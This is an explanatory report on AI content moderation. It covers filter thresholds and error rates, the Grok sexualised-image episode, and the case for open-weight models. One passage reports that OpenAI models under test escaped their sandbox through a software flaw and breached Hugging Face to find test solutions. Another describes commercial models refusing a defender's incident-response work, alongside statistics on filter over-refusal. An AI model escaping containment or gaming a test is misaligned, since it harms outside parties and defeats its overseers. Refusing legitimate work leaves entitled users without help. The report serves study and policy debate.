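These labels don't prevent anyone from making a fake, and a missing label doesn't mean a picture is real. The picture may have lost its metadata or come from a model that never added any.

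### One score, two kinds of error

A classifier usually gives a score, say between 0 and 1, rather than a yes or no, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the system blocks content. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free filter of this kind, which other companies can build into their own products. The filter returns a score for each of 13 categories, such as violence or harassment, together with a yes-or-no flag.

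Suppose a developer tests a filter on 100 forbidden pictures and 100 allowed ones. With the threshold at 0.9, the filter might catch 70 forbidden pictures and wrongly block one allowed picture. At 0.5 it might catch 90 and wrongly block six, and at 0.2 it might catch 98 and wrongly block 25. Lowering the threshold on the same classifier reduces missed violations but increases over-refusal, because some allowed pictures, such as medical photographs or classical nudes, look a lot like forbidden ones.

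The right threshold for blocking a picture depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that the picture breaks the policy, M the harm of missing a violation, and B the harm of blocking an allowed picture. Blocking does less expected harm than allowing when p × M > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + M). A provider that considers a missed violation 99 times as bad as a wrongful block should block any picture with more than a 1 per cent chance of breaking the policy. If it considers a miss only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. This is a good reason to treat suspected child abuse more strictly than cartoon violence. The calculation works only if the filter's scores are accurate probabilities, which developers have to check.

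At a given threshold, a filter's recall is the share of forbidden items it catches, and its precision is the share of its blocks that are correct. OpenAI rates its free filter with a single score that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. In tests on text from 2024, the filter scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. A developer who relies on it to catch such harassment will therefore miss many threats or wrongly block many messages, whatever threshold they choose.

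A classifier with a single threshold can also miss more abuse in some groups than in others. When OpenAI tested its new child-abuse classifier, the main signal detected about 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups it reported. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that if the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, since other classifier makers publish no comparable figures and may have the same problem. Organisations that use a classifier also need its error rates to decide where to set the threshold and when to involve a human reviewer.

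### What the tests found

OpenAI tested the filters for GPT-4o's image generation, released in March 2025, first alone and then together with refusals by the chat model. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that adding the refusals raised the share of tests with no unsafe result from 95.5 to 97.1 per cent, but lowered the share of acceptable requests that the system did not refuse from 94.1 to 85.6 per cent.

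OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters by running thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model that did not refuse, then measuring how the filters handled the resulting videos. The table gives the results as error rates.

| Kind of content | Forbidden videos missed | Allowed videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual, without a real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual, with a real person's likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
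| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

The self-harm filter missed the least and over-refused the most, as one would expect from a low threshold. Filtering of sexual videos was better on both measures when they included a real person's likeness, so OpenAI's choice of threshold can't fully explain that difference. Perhaps a recognisable person makes forbidden videos easier to tell from permitted ones.

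The 2026 results for ChatGPT's image generator look better at first sight. In version 2.5, 1.09 per cent of adversarial prompts to the Sunburst model produced a forbidden picture that the user would have seen, compared with 1.41 per cent for the related Flare model. The figure for version 2.0 on the same test was 1.64 per cent. The next table shows the Sunburst results by type of prompt.

| Kind of test prompt | Safe picture made | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
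|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other, including fabricated or compromising pictures of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |

The last column overstates the filters' reliability because most of the prompts produced safe pictures, leaving nothing to catch. Without those prompts, the filter missed about 5 per cent of the remaining cases overall, but the rate was well under 1 per cent for sexual prompts and about 22 per cent for wrongdoing. Nudity is easier to see in a picture than a criminal purpose, which may explain much of the difference.

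The percentages also make the improvement between versions look more certain than it is. OpenAI acknowledges that none of the differences in forbidden pictures shown was statistically significant. The results for sexual prompts are consistent with a set of only 193, which would mean that version 2.0 let through four pictures and Sunburst one. Sunburst showed no forbidden pictures in the extremism category, but the figures there are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. A filter with a true failure rate of 7 per cent would make no errors on 39 prompts about one time in 17.

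All of these rates come from prompts that OpenAI designed to provoke forbidden pictures. Most people ask for nothing of the kind, so the rates don't show how often pictures made with ChatGPT break the rules. Rates from different cards also aren't directly comparable. Version 2.0's own card implies that 0.9 per cent of test pictures were forbidden and missed by the filters, while the later card gives the same version 1.64 per cent on a different test.

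The cards for versions 2.0 and 2.5 give no rate of over-refusal. A company can always reduce the number of forbidden pictures by blocking more of everything, so without both error rates, outsiders can't tell whether the filter in version 2.5 distinguishes better between allowed and forbidden pictures or has just become stricter.

### When a second filter helps

Adding a filter helps only if it catches things that the existing one misses. If two filters each catch 90 per cent of forbidden pictures and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 1 per cent (10 per cent of 10 per cent). If they were trained on the same examples and miss the same pictures, together they will still miss 10 per cent.

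OpenAI measured this overlap for version 2.0. In standard mode, the test produced 685 pictures that an automated grader judged forbidden, by consensus over ten judgements. The image check caught 598 of them, and the prompt check would have caught 529. Together they caught 658, or 96.1 per cent, and missed 27. They would have missed about 20 if their mistakes had been unrelated, so they tended somewhat to miss the same pictures, but the prompt check still caught 60 of the 87 that the image check missed.

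In thinking mode the same two checks caught only 87.5 per cent of forbidden pictures, missing 58 of 464. The model had already turned many harmful requests into safe pictures, and the forbidden ones that remained may have been less obvious. Because the model produced fewer forbidden pictures in this mode, the final result was almost identical in the two modes, with more than 99 per cent of test pictures either harmless or blocked.

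Adding filters can also increase wrongful blocks. If either of two filters can block a request, and each wrongly blocks a different 2 per cent of allowed requests, users lose 4 per cent of them. A second filter that misses the same prohibited content as the first is therefore a poor choice, because it can still add wrongful blocks while catching almost nothing new.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

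When few requests break the rules, most of the requests that an accurate filter blocks can be legitimate. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1 per cent violate its policy, and its filter catches 97 per cent of the violations and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of everything else. The filter would block 9,700 violations and 19,800 legitimate requests, so about two-thirds of its blocks would be wrong. These rates are assumed, but they are not far from those OpenAI has reported in tests.

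| | Blocked | Allowed through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break the policy | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Requests that the policy allows | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| All requests | 29,500 | 970,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the filter's 29,500 blocks, 19,800 (about two-thirds) were mistakes. It wrongly blocked only a small share of allowed requests, but allowed requests outnumbered forbidden ones 99 to 1. If only one request in a thousand broke the policy, about 95 per cent of the same filter's blocks would be mistakes.

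People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At the assumed rates, 4 billion requests would lead to 1.2 million missed violations and 79 million wrongful blocks every week. The true figures could be far lower or higher, as OpenAI does not publish the share of its ordinary traffic that breaks the rules.

A wrongful block matters little if the user can reword the request, but much more if it leads to a penalty. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT detects an attempt to find child abuse material, it now removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities. A filter that triggers such penalties needs either high precision or a person to check its findings.

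One remedy is a slower, more careful check of the requests the filter has flagged, which in the example number 29,500 out of a million. If this check released 90 per cent of the wrongful blocks, 1,980 would remain. If it also mistakenly released 3 per cent of the correct ones, another 291 violations would get through. Mistakes would then make up about 17 per cent of all blocks, but the number of missed violations would nearly double.

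A better classifier can improve precision without missing more abuse. OpenAI estimated that its new child-abuse classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive images, so each flag would be about twice as likely to be right. Results at other companies varied with what they counted. At fal, which runs generative models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes a video tool, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures come from real use, so they are a better guide to precision than an adversarial test, but they can't measure how much abuse the classifiers missed.

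### What users experience

*"I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy"*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper by Gao, Chen and colleagues, examined the moderation policies of 14 generative AI tools available on the web and analysed Reddit discussions of such tools to learn how users felt about the rules. The policies covered moderation broadly but gave few practical details, and they were vague about how users could appeal.

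The Reddit discussions suggested that filters often stopped malicious requests, but users were frequently frustrated by the filters' failures and by the poor support they received afterwards. The discussions don show how common wrongful blocks are, because people with a complaint are more likely to post than people who got the picture they expected. They do help explain why wrongful blocks annoy people so much, since a user who doesn't know which rule a request broke can't tell whether to reword it, appeal or give up.

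Vague messages avoid teaching abusers how to adjust their next attempt. But they also give no clear explanation to the many honest users, including novelists, sex educators and security researchers, whose legitimate work often resembles the material a filter is designed to detect.

### What no filter can see in a picture

Better classifiers will reduce both false positives and false negatives when the image alone shows whether it breaks the rules, but much deceptive media can't be judged that way. An image doesn't show whether the person in it consented, for example, and OpenAI's free moderation filter has no category for lack of consent, impersonation or forgery. The filter checks images only for sexual content, violence and self-harm, and even its category for sexual content involving minors applies only to text.

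Intent is just as hard to detect. A picture of a dented car could be used to teach insurance assessors or to support a false claim. A filter can't detect later use at all, because it hasn't happened yet when the filter runs. A film-maker's image of a flooded city becomes deceptive when somebody else posts it as news. OpenAI concedes that some deceptive content depends heavily on context and that classifiers can't easily detect it.

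Providers therefore look for evidence of consent outside the picture. Sora 2's cameo feature recorded permission from people who had signed up, so OpenAI did not have to guess whether they had consented. Blanket bans remove the need to check for consent. Both approaches depend on the company choosing to apply them, and xAI's choices for Grok allowed users to make sexualised pictures of real people in public.

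An account's history can also help, since fifty requests for slightly different receipts look more suspicious than one. But determined users sometimes get past filters, and if a user divides the work among several companies' tools, each company sees only a few ordinary-looking requests.

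## Does keeping a model closed prevent abuse? The case of Grok

xAI runs its chatbot, Grok, on its own computers, so it can check every request and every finished picture, as OpenAI does. Yet in late December 2025, xAI let people on X, its social network, use Grok to turn photos of real women and children into sexualised images, which Grok then posted publicly. By early January, Grok was producing thousands of these images an hour.

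### The choices that made it easy

xAI had decided months earlier to allow sexual material. In August 2025 it introduced a "spicy mode" that let people generate adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's website, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European research group. Kamachee and colleagues call Grok's video generator fairly unique among leading closed models because xAI enabled such output on purpose. In November 2025, they found that it accounted for 12.7 per cent of the discussion of sexual AI video in their Reddit sample. Its share of the non-sexual discussion was larger still, whereas the open-weight model Wan 2.x had a larger share of the sexual discussion. That was a count of search results, not of abuse, and it predates the events on X.

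The next choice was to let users edit other people's photos. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) traces the images to a new feature that altered online pictures of real people from a short written request. X offered it free, with daily limits. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok posted the result in the same thread, where the stranger's followers could see it.

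For *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' first report on the episode, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95 per cent were replies, nearly all to other people's posts. Many of the posts only asked Grok a question, so the figures don't show how often the photos Grok edited belonged to someone else. Bouchaud also describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request. Other users then asked Grok for sexualised versions and got them.

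Plain requests were enough, so users didn't have to trick the system. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically blocked requests for nudity but fulfilled requests to put people in revealing clothes. So xAI had some working safeguards but set them to allow most of what these users wanted.

Elon Musk, who controls the company, then drew attention to the tool on 31 December by sharing a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body added to it. In the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Requests to undress people had been growing throughout December, so his posts probably sped up an existing trend.

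### What the rules said

X's terms already prohibited non-consensual sexualised content, and X had told European regulators that its rules applied however a user produced the content. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which commits developers to identify risks including child abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. xAI's terms made users responsible for whatever Grok generated for them.

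Musk took the same position on 3 January, when he wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. This treats Grok like a camera or a photo editor. But xAI's software made these images and the company published them on Grok's own account, so banning the person who requested an image would not have removed it.

xAI itself said little at first. A widely quoted apology, for an image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16, was text that Grok had generated at a user's request, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out.

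### Why the counts differ

Several groups tried to measure the abuse while it was happening. Bouchaud had Google's Gemini model label each image and checked 100 by hand. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to identify images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then reviewed a selection themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group that Musk had sued in 2023, estimated the total from a random sample. The Decoder reproduces its figures.

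Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, produced the hourly counts. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported the first count, and Fortune (2026) added that 85 per cent of Grok's images in that analysis were sexualised. The often-cited peak of 7,751 comes from her later analysis, which NBC News reported and Kamachee and colleagues cite.

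| Who counted | Images examined | Dates | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, collected without a content filter | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, scaled to 4.4 million | 1 to 7 January, scaled to 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
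| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, scaled to 4.6 million | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3.0 million |
| Oh, first analysis | Grok's posts over 24 hours | 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Oh, later analysis | One hour of Grok's posts | 8 January | Sexualised images | 7,751 |

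Much of the gap between 1.8 million and 3.0 million comes from what each group counted. Conger and colleagues counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, while the Center included men and children and treated swimwear as sexual. Bouchaud's results are consistent with this. Women made up 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire, so about 43 per cent of all the images in that sample showed a woman dressed that way. Conger and colleagues found a figure close to this, 41 per cent, with different software and a different sample.

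Chance explains very little of the gap. The Center's 65 per cent comes from a random sample of 20,000, so its margin of error is less than one percentage point. Its estimate for children is less precise. It found 101 sexualised images of likely children and scaled that up to 23,338, but a count of 101 is consistent with a total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Oh's hourly figures are harder to reconcile with the others. If 6,700 sexualised images were 85 per cent of the total, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour. The 4.4 million in the *Times* investigation works out at about 20,000 an hour over nine days. The Center's estimate averages about 11,400 sexualised images an hour, well above the peak of 7,751 in Oh's figures. Either Oh measured during quieter periods or her collection missed many posts, so 7,751 is better read as a minimum for Grok's busiest hour. Counts that covered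 only part of the stream were far lower. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, reported roughly one non-consensual image a minute in the images it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator.

Oh also found that the five other leading sites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 new images an hour. The gap is large, but many nudify services deliver images privately to customers, so outside researchers can't count them.

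None of these studies measured consent. Newswav reported that the Center could not tell whether the person pictured had agreed to the image, or whether the original photo was already sexualised. Some people asked Grok to edit pictures of themselves. The totals are therefore estimates of all sexualised images, and the number of NCII images must be somewhat smaller.

The studies also covered only what Grok posted publicly on X. Grok's official account said in January that users had made more than 5.5 billion images in 30 days, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. If that figure is right, the 4.4 million public images were about 0.3 per cent of nine days' output. Bouchaud's sample contained no private images or ordinary text conversations, so his report can't show that undressing people without consent is the main use of Grok, although *Position*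 (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026) cites it for that claim.

### What the company changed, and how fast

X made its first change on 8 January, when it began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's account. The number of images fell sharply, and the share made by verified users rose from 22 per cent to virtually all. AI Forensics objected that X was charging for the ability to make these images instead of removing it. The standalone Grok app still let people generate images without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

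On 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10 per cent of the images AI Forensics collected showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. AI Forensics took this as a sign that X had added safeguards. The subscription rule had also changed who was making requests, so a better filter may not explain the whole drop. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d*, another study of the episode, also found that even basic safeguards could reduce the abuse. It traced a substantial share of the abusive images to a small number of prolific accounts, which X could have closed at any time.

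On 14 January X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The block on editing photos this way applied worldwide, but the block on generating new pictures of this kind applied only where they were illegal. Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Users could still make sexualised pictures of imaginary people, which Musk defended as in line with American standards for adult content, according to The Tatva.

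The new rules did not cover Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it involving people who might have been minors. On 20 January, AI Forensics could still use Grok to make sexualised images of people. In March, xAI limited image generation to subscribers on the app and website too.

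Because the weights had never left xAI's computers, the company could restrict every user of X within a day and remove most of the revealing pictures within about a week. But xAI had the same control in December and made no major change until Grok had posted millions of images. The company had a commercial reason to wait. X's head of product said on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, though he didn't mention the images. Musk at first treated the demands for limits as an attempt to censor X, and the company gave way only as several countries moved towards bans, according to Social Media Today.

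### Regulators, courts and app stores

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January, and all three had restored access by the start of February after the company promised or made changes. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and California's attorney general also opened one. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and the episode later helped prompt an EU ban on AI tools for making such images.

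AI Forensics noted that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, applied to X but not to Grok's separate website and apps. Pressure on X could therefore push the same abuse onto a service the law didn't cover. xAI had tightened its safeguards on X but left the website more permissive.

Apple and Google had removed similar apps by other developers from their app stores. They did not remove Grok or respond to questions about it, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Grok's many ordinary uses may have made them more reluctant to remove it than a single-purpose nudify app. In October 2026, Apple rewrote its guidelines to ban nudify apps explicitly, including those disguised as photo editors. Sherman (2026), who campaigns against the stores' profits from such apps, points out in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that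 Apple's rules already prohibited them. Both companies still offered Grok in early December.

Some of the people in the pictures sued. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Fortune that users had made explicit images of her, including some that showed her as a minor. She sued xAI in January. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, and a British member of parliament sued in June.

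Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine the company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In October it began deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). By then X had fixed a fault that let some users see pornography without proving their age, so Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaint handling. The same article cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said they had not consented. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) had reported in June that such material was still on the platform.

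SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026. On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia brought the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Oregon is suing under its consumer protection law, alleging that the companies misrepresented Grok's safety features and hid known risks. If a court accepts this argument, a provider that advertises safeguards it doesn't apply could be liable for the advertising as well as for the images.

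The company replied that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok. It blamed users who had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and said it had acted promptly (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). AI Forensics found that users could get the public images on X in early January just by asking, though some people may well have had to work around the safeguards to get explicit pictures from Grok's app. X imposed its first restriction 11 days after Grok posted the picture of the two girls.

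## What does open release offer that a restricted service cannot?

xAI had full control over Grok and for weeks barely used it. In July 2026, other providers' safeguards caused the opposite problem. Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, was investigating a break-in on its own servers when the commercial models it turned to for help refused much of the work. It finished the job with an open-weight model on its own machines.

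Someone who holds a model's weights can run the model without asking permission, keep it unchanged, examine its internal workings and alter it. Most of the case for open release is based on those abilities.

### The July 2026 intrusion

The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own models. According to OpenAI (2026), it was running an internal test called ExploitGym, in which models try to find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and left off the filters it uses in public. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that month, and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

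The test ran in an isolated environment whose only way out was a program for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program, used it to reach the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they set up a base on code that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unsecured. They then gave Hugging Face a malicious dataset, and the site's software ran code from the dataset while processing it. With that access, the models stole credentials and moved through several internal systems.

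Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. The intruder read some records of search queries and five customer datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets.

Hugging Face noticed the attack through an AI system that sorts its security alerts. Its staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first sent this material, which was full of real attack commands and malicious code, to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face later named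 the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Forlini reports that, by Hugging Face's account, the models "refused a large part of that work", so they may have done some of it.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in mid-June. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, identify the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. The team also used open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, to decode most of the intruder's encrypted commands.

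Running GLM-5.2 locally also kept the log on Hugging Face's own systems. The log referred to credentials for the company's services, and sending it to a provider would have put that information on another company's computers during a security crisis. Hospitals with patient records and lawyers with client files have a similar reason to want a model they can run on their own computers.

Hugging Face added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." This caveat is sensible, because a hosted model whose filter accepted any log of attack commands would also help attackers find out why an attack was failing. Hugging Face shared its experience with the providers and advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an attack.

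The attacking models were closed, so the episode does not show criminals using open weights. But GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because it did not refuse, and it would comply just as readily with requests from an intruder who downloaded it. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that attackers ignore safeguards anyway and that defenders need the same capabilities. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, notes that Delangue's business is built on open models.

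### Would approved access have been enough?

OpenAI and Anthropic both had programmes that relaxed safeguards for approved security workers. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports the view of Diana Kelley, a security executive, that no leading provider gave legitimate investigators a verified way around its safeguards, which was too strong. OpenAI started its programme in February, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), but Hugging Face joined only after the attack.

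Anthropic's programme at the time covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. The company aimed to answer applications within two business days. A victim that applied on Monday 13 July, the day the attack ended, might have waited until Wednesday to begin an analysis that took Hugging Face hours. Approval before the attack would have avoided the delay and probably many of the refusals, though Anthropic warned that its safeguards could still block approved users' legitimate work.

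A restricted service would not have kept the data in-house. Anthropic required everyone in its programme to let it retain their data, and OpenAI warned that customers who did not allow retention might get only limited access to its more permissive models.

Anthropic has since improved its terms. Its *Cyber Verification Program* page, updated in October 2026, lists incident response and malware analysis among the uses allowed for the lowest tier of approved users, and some organisations can now avoid data retention. A company that enrolled under these rules before an attack would be better placed than Hugging Face was, but it would still have to send the log to Anthropic or to a cloud company that runs Anthropic's models.

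Governments can also cut off access to a hosted model. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the decision. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the administration made limits on cybersecurity abilities a condition of releasing American models. If so, the refusals Hugging Face met were not entirely the provider's choice.

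OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* proposes attaching proof to a request, so that a provider could verify who was asking and where the logs came from. The provider could then make a narrow exception without relaxing its safeguards for everyone. OpenMined is promoting its own technology, but it seems right that the provider's models could have done the work and that the provider had no way to check that Hugging Face was entitled to ask for it.

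### Looking inside a model

A user of a hosted model usually sees only its answers. Someone with the weights can also record the numbers the network calculates while producing an answer, change some of them and see how the answer changes.

Open weights let researchers inspect and change a model's internal activity, as Soligo, Turner and colleagues did in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Other researchers had found that training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Soligo and colleagues retrained an open-weight Qwen model on examples such as bad medical advice and found a pattern of internal activity linked to the bad behaviour. When they suppressed that pattern in other versions of the model, trained on different data, those versions also behaved better.

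OpenAI's researchers published related work on GPT-4o around the same time. They could examine the model's internals because they worked for the company that owned it, but outsiders could not repeat their measurements.

This kind of research also matters for deceptive media. A developer training an image model to resist abusive edits needs to know whether the training removes the model's ability to make them or only hides it. Outside scientists can examine that directly only if they have the weights.

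### Repeating an experiment

Providers update and retire hosted models on their own schedule. OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-4.5 to developers in February 2025 and withdrew it from its API that July. After that, neither the people who had run experiments on it through the API nor readers who doubted their results could repeat those experiments on the same model.

A researcher who uses an open-weight model can save the weights with the test questions and the code. Another team can then run the same test years later, although differences in hardware and software may slightly change the answers. Hugging Face could rerun its analysis of the log on the same GLM-5.2, even if Z.ai stopped distributing the model.

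### Neglected languages and forbidden subjects

A company has little commercial reason to build a good model for a language with few paying customers. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre did some of this work with Apertus, a language model they released in September 2025. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and about 40 per cent of the text was not in English. A group that speaks one of those languages can download Apertus and train it further on its own texts. A model trained on many languages may still write poorly in those for which little text exists.

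People can also adapt a hosted model if the provider offers training through an interface, but only for uses the provider allows. Klyman points out that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use. A customer who thinks a rule is wrong can complain or change providers.

Open weights let users retrain a model to remove restrictions they object to. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese language model DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. DeepSeek could not prevent this, and few people outside China would want it to be able to. OpenMined cites a Stanford analysis that found such censorship is often fairly easy to remove, although deeper biases in favour of the state may remain.

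Users who can train away a model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen can also train away refusals that most people support, such as a refusal to undress someone in a photo.

### Competition

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it was both capable and open. According to Forlini, Business Insider reported that it matched Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. OpenMined says that organisations outside China, including Airbnb and the investment firm Bridgewater, have begun to evaluate or adopt Chinese open models alongside American ones.

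If the licence allows it, any company with enough computing power can sell access to an open-weight model. Customers can then change supplier without changing model, which limits what a supplier can charge and the terms it can impose. Customers can also run the model themselves.

This competition depends on companies continuing to publish strong models. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, and OpenMined mentions reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to its best systems. Models already downloaded would keep working, but users could stop receiving better ones.

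Companies that profit from open models are lobbying to keep them available. After the intrusion, the chip maker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 organisations that promised to develop open security tools. Platformer regards it mostly as a lobbying effort to present open models as safety tools while governments consider limiting them.

### Testing a service without permission

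A researcher who wants to know whether a hosted image generator will make a fake nude has to try to make one with it. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to bypass its safeguards, so the researcher breaks the rules even if they use a photo of a consenting volunteer and report the result only to OpenAI. The policy allows model evaluation and benchmarking, but it doesn't explain how these differ from safety testing.

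The provider of a restricted service can end a study by closing the researcher's account. Midjourney did this to the artist Reid Southen, who had been testing whether its image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films. It also closed new accounts he opened to continue testing. Klyman warns that strict enforcement of usage policies can keep researchers out in this way.

Researchers in the United States also face legal risks. Anti-hacking law and the copyright ban on breaking digital locks may both apply to someone who gets around a safeguard. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Copyright Office acknowledged a gap in protection for AI research but did not grant an exemption. Existing exceptions cover security research. Work done for other purposes, which could include a study of whether a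 filter protects women as well as men, is more exposed.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, proposed a remedy in 2024. Their accompanying study of seven major developers found that none gave researchers a full exemption from its rules. They asked companies for two commitments:

- **Legal safe harbour:** the company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find.
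- **Technical safe harbour:** the company promises not to suspend researchers' accounts for such testing. To stop abusers from posing as researchers, an independent body could vet applicants, and the company could give reasons for any suspension and hear appeals.

Researchers need both a promise that the company won't sue them and protection from losing their accounts, because either one is of little use without the other. Independent vetting also matters, since a company that picks its own testers can leave out its harshest critics.

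Companies have adopted only parts of this. In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that major developers still offered no comprehensive protection for outside evaluation and that their policies often discouraged it. In January 2026, the security company HackerOne published a standard set of legal protections for good-faith AI research, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), but they cover only research on systems whose owners have adopted them.

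Most other progress has come through testing that companies arrange themselves. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages list a bounty programme for flaws in model safety and a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved, and announced that the two groups would publish their findings and the terms of their engagement. But OpenAI's usage policy still bans safety tests that the company hasn't asked for. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to protect independent safety research by law.

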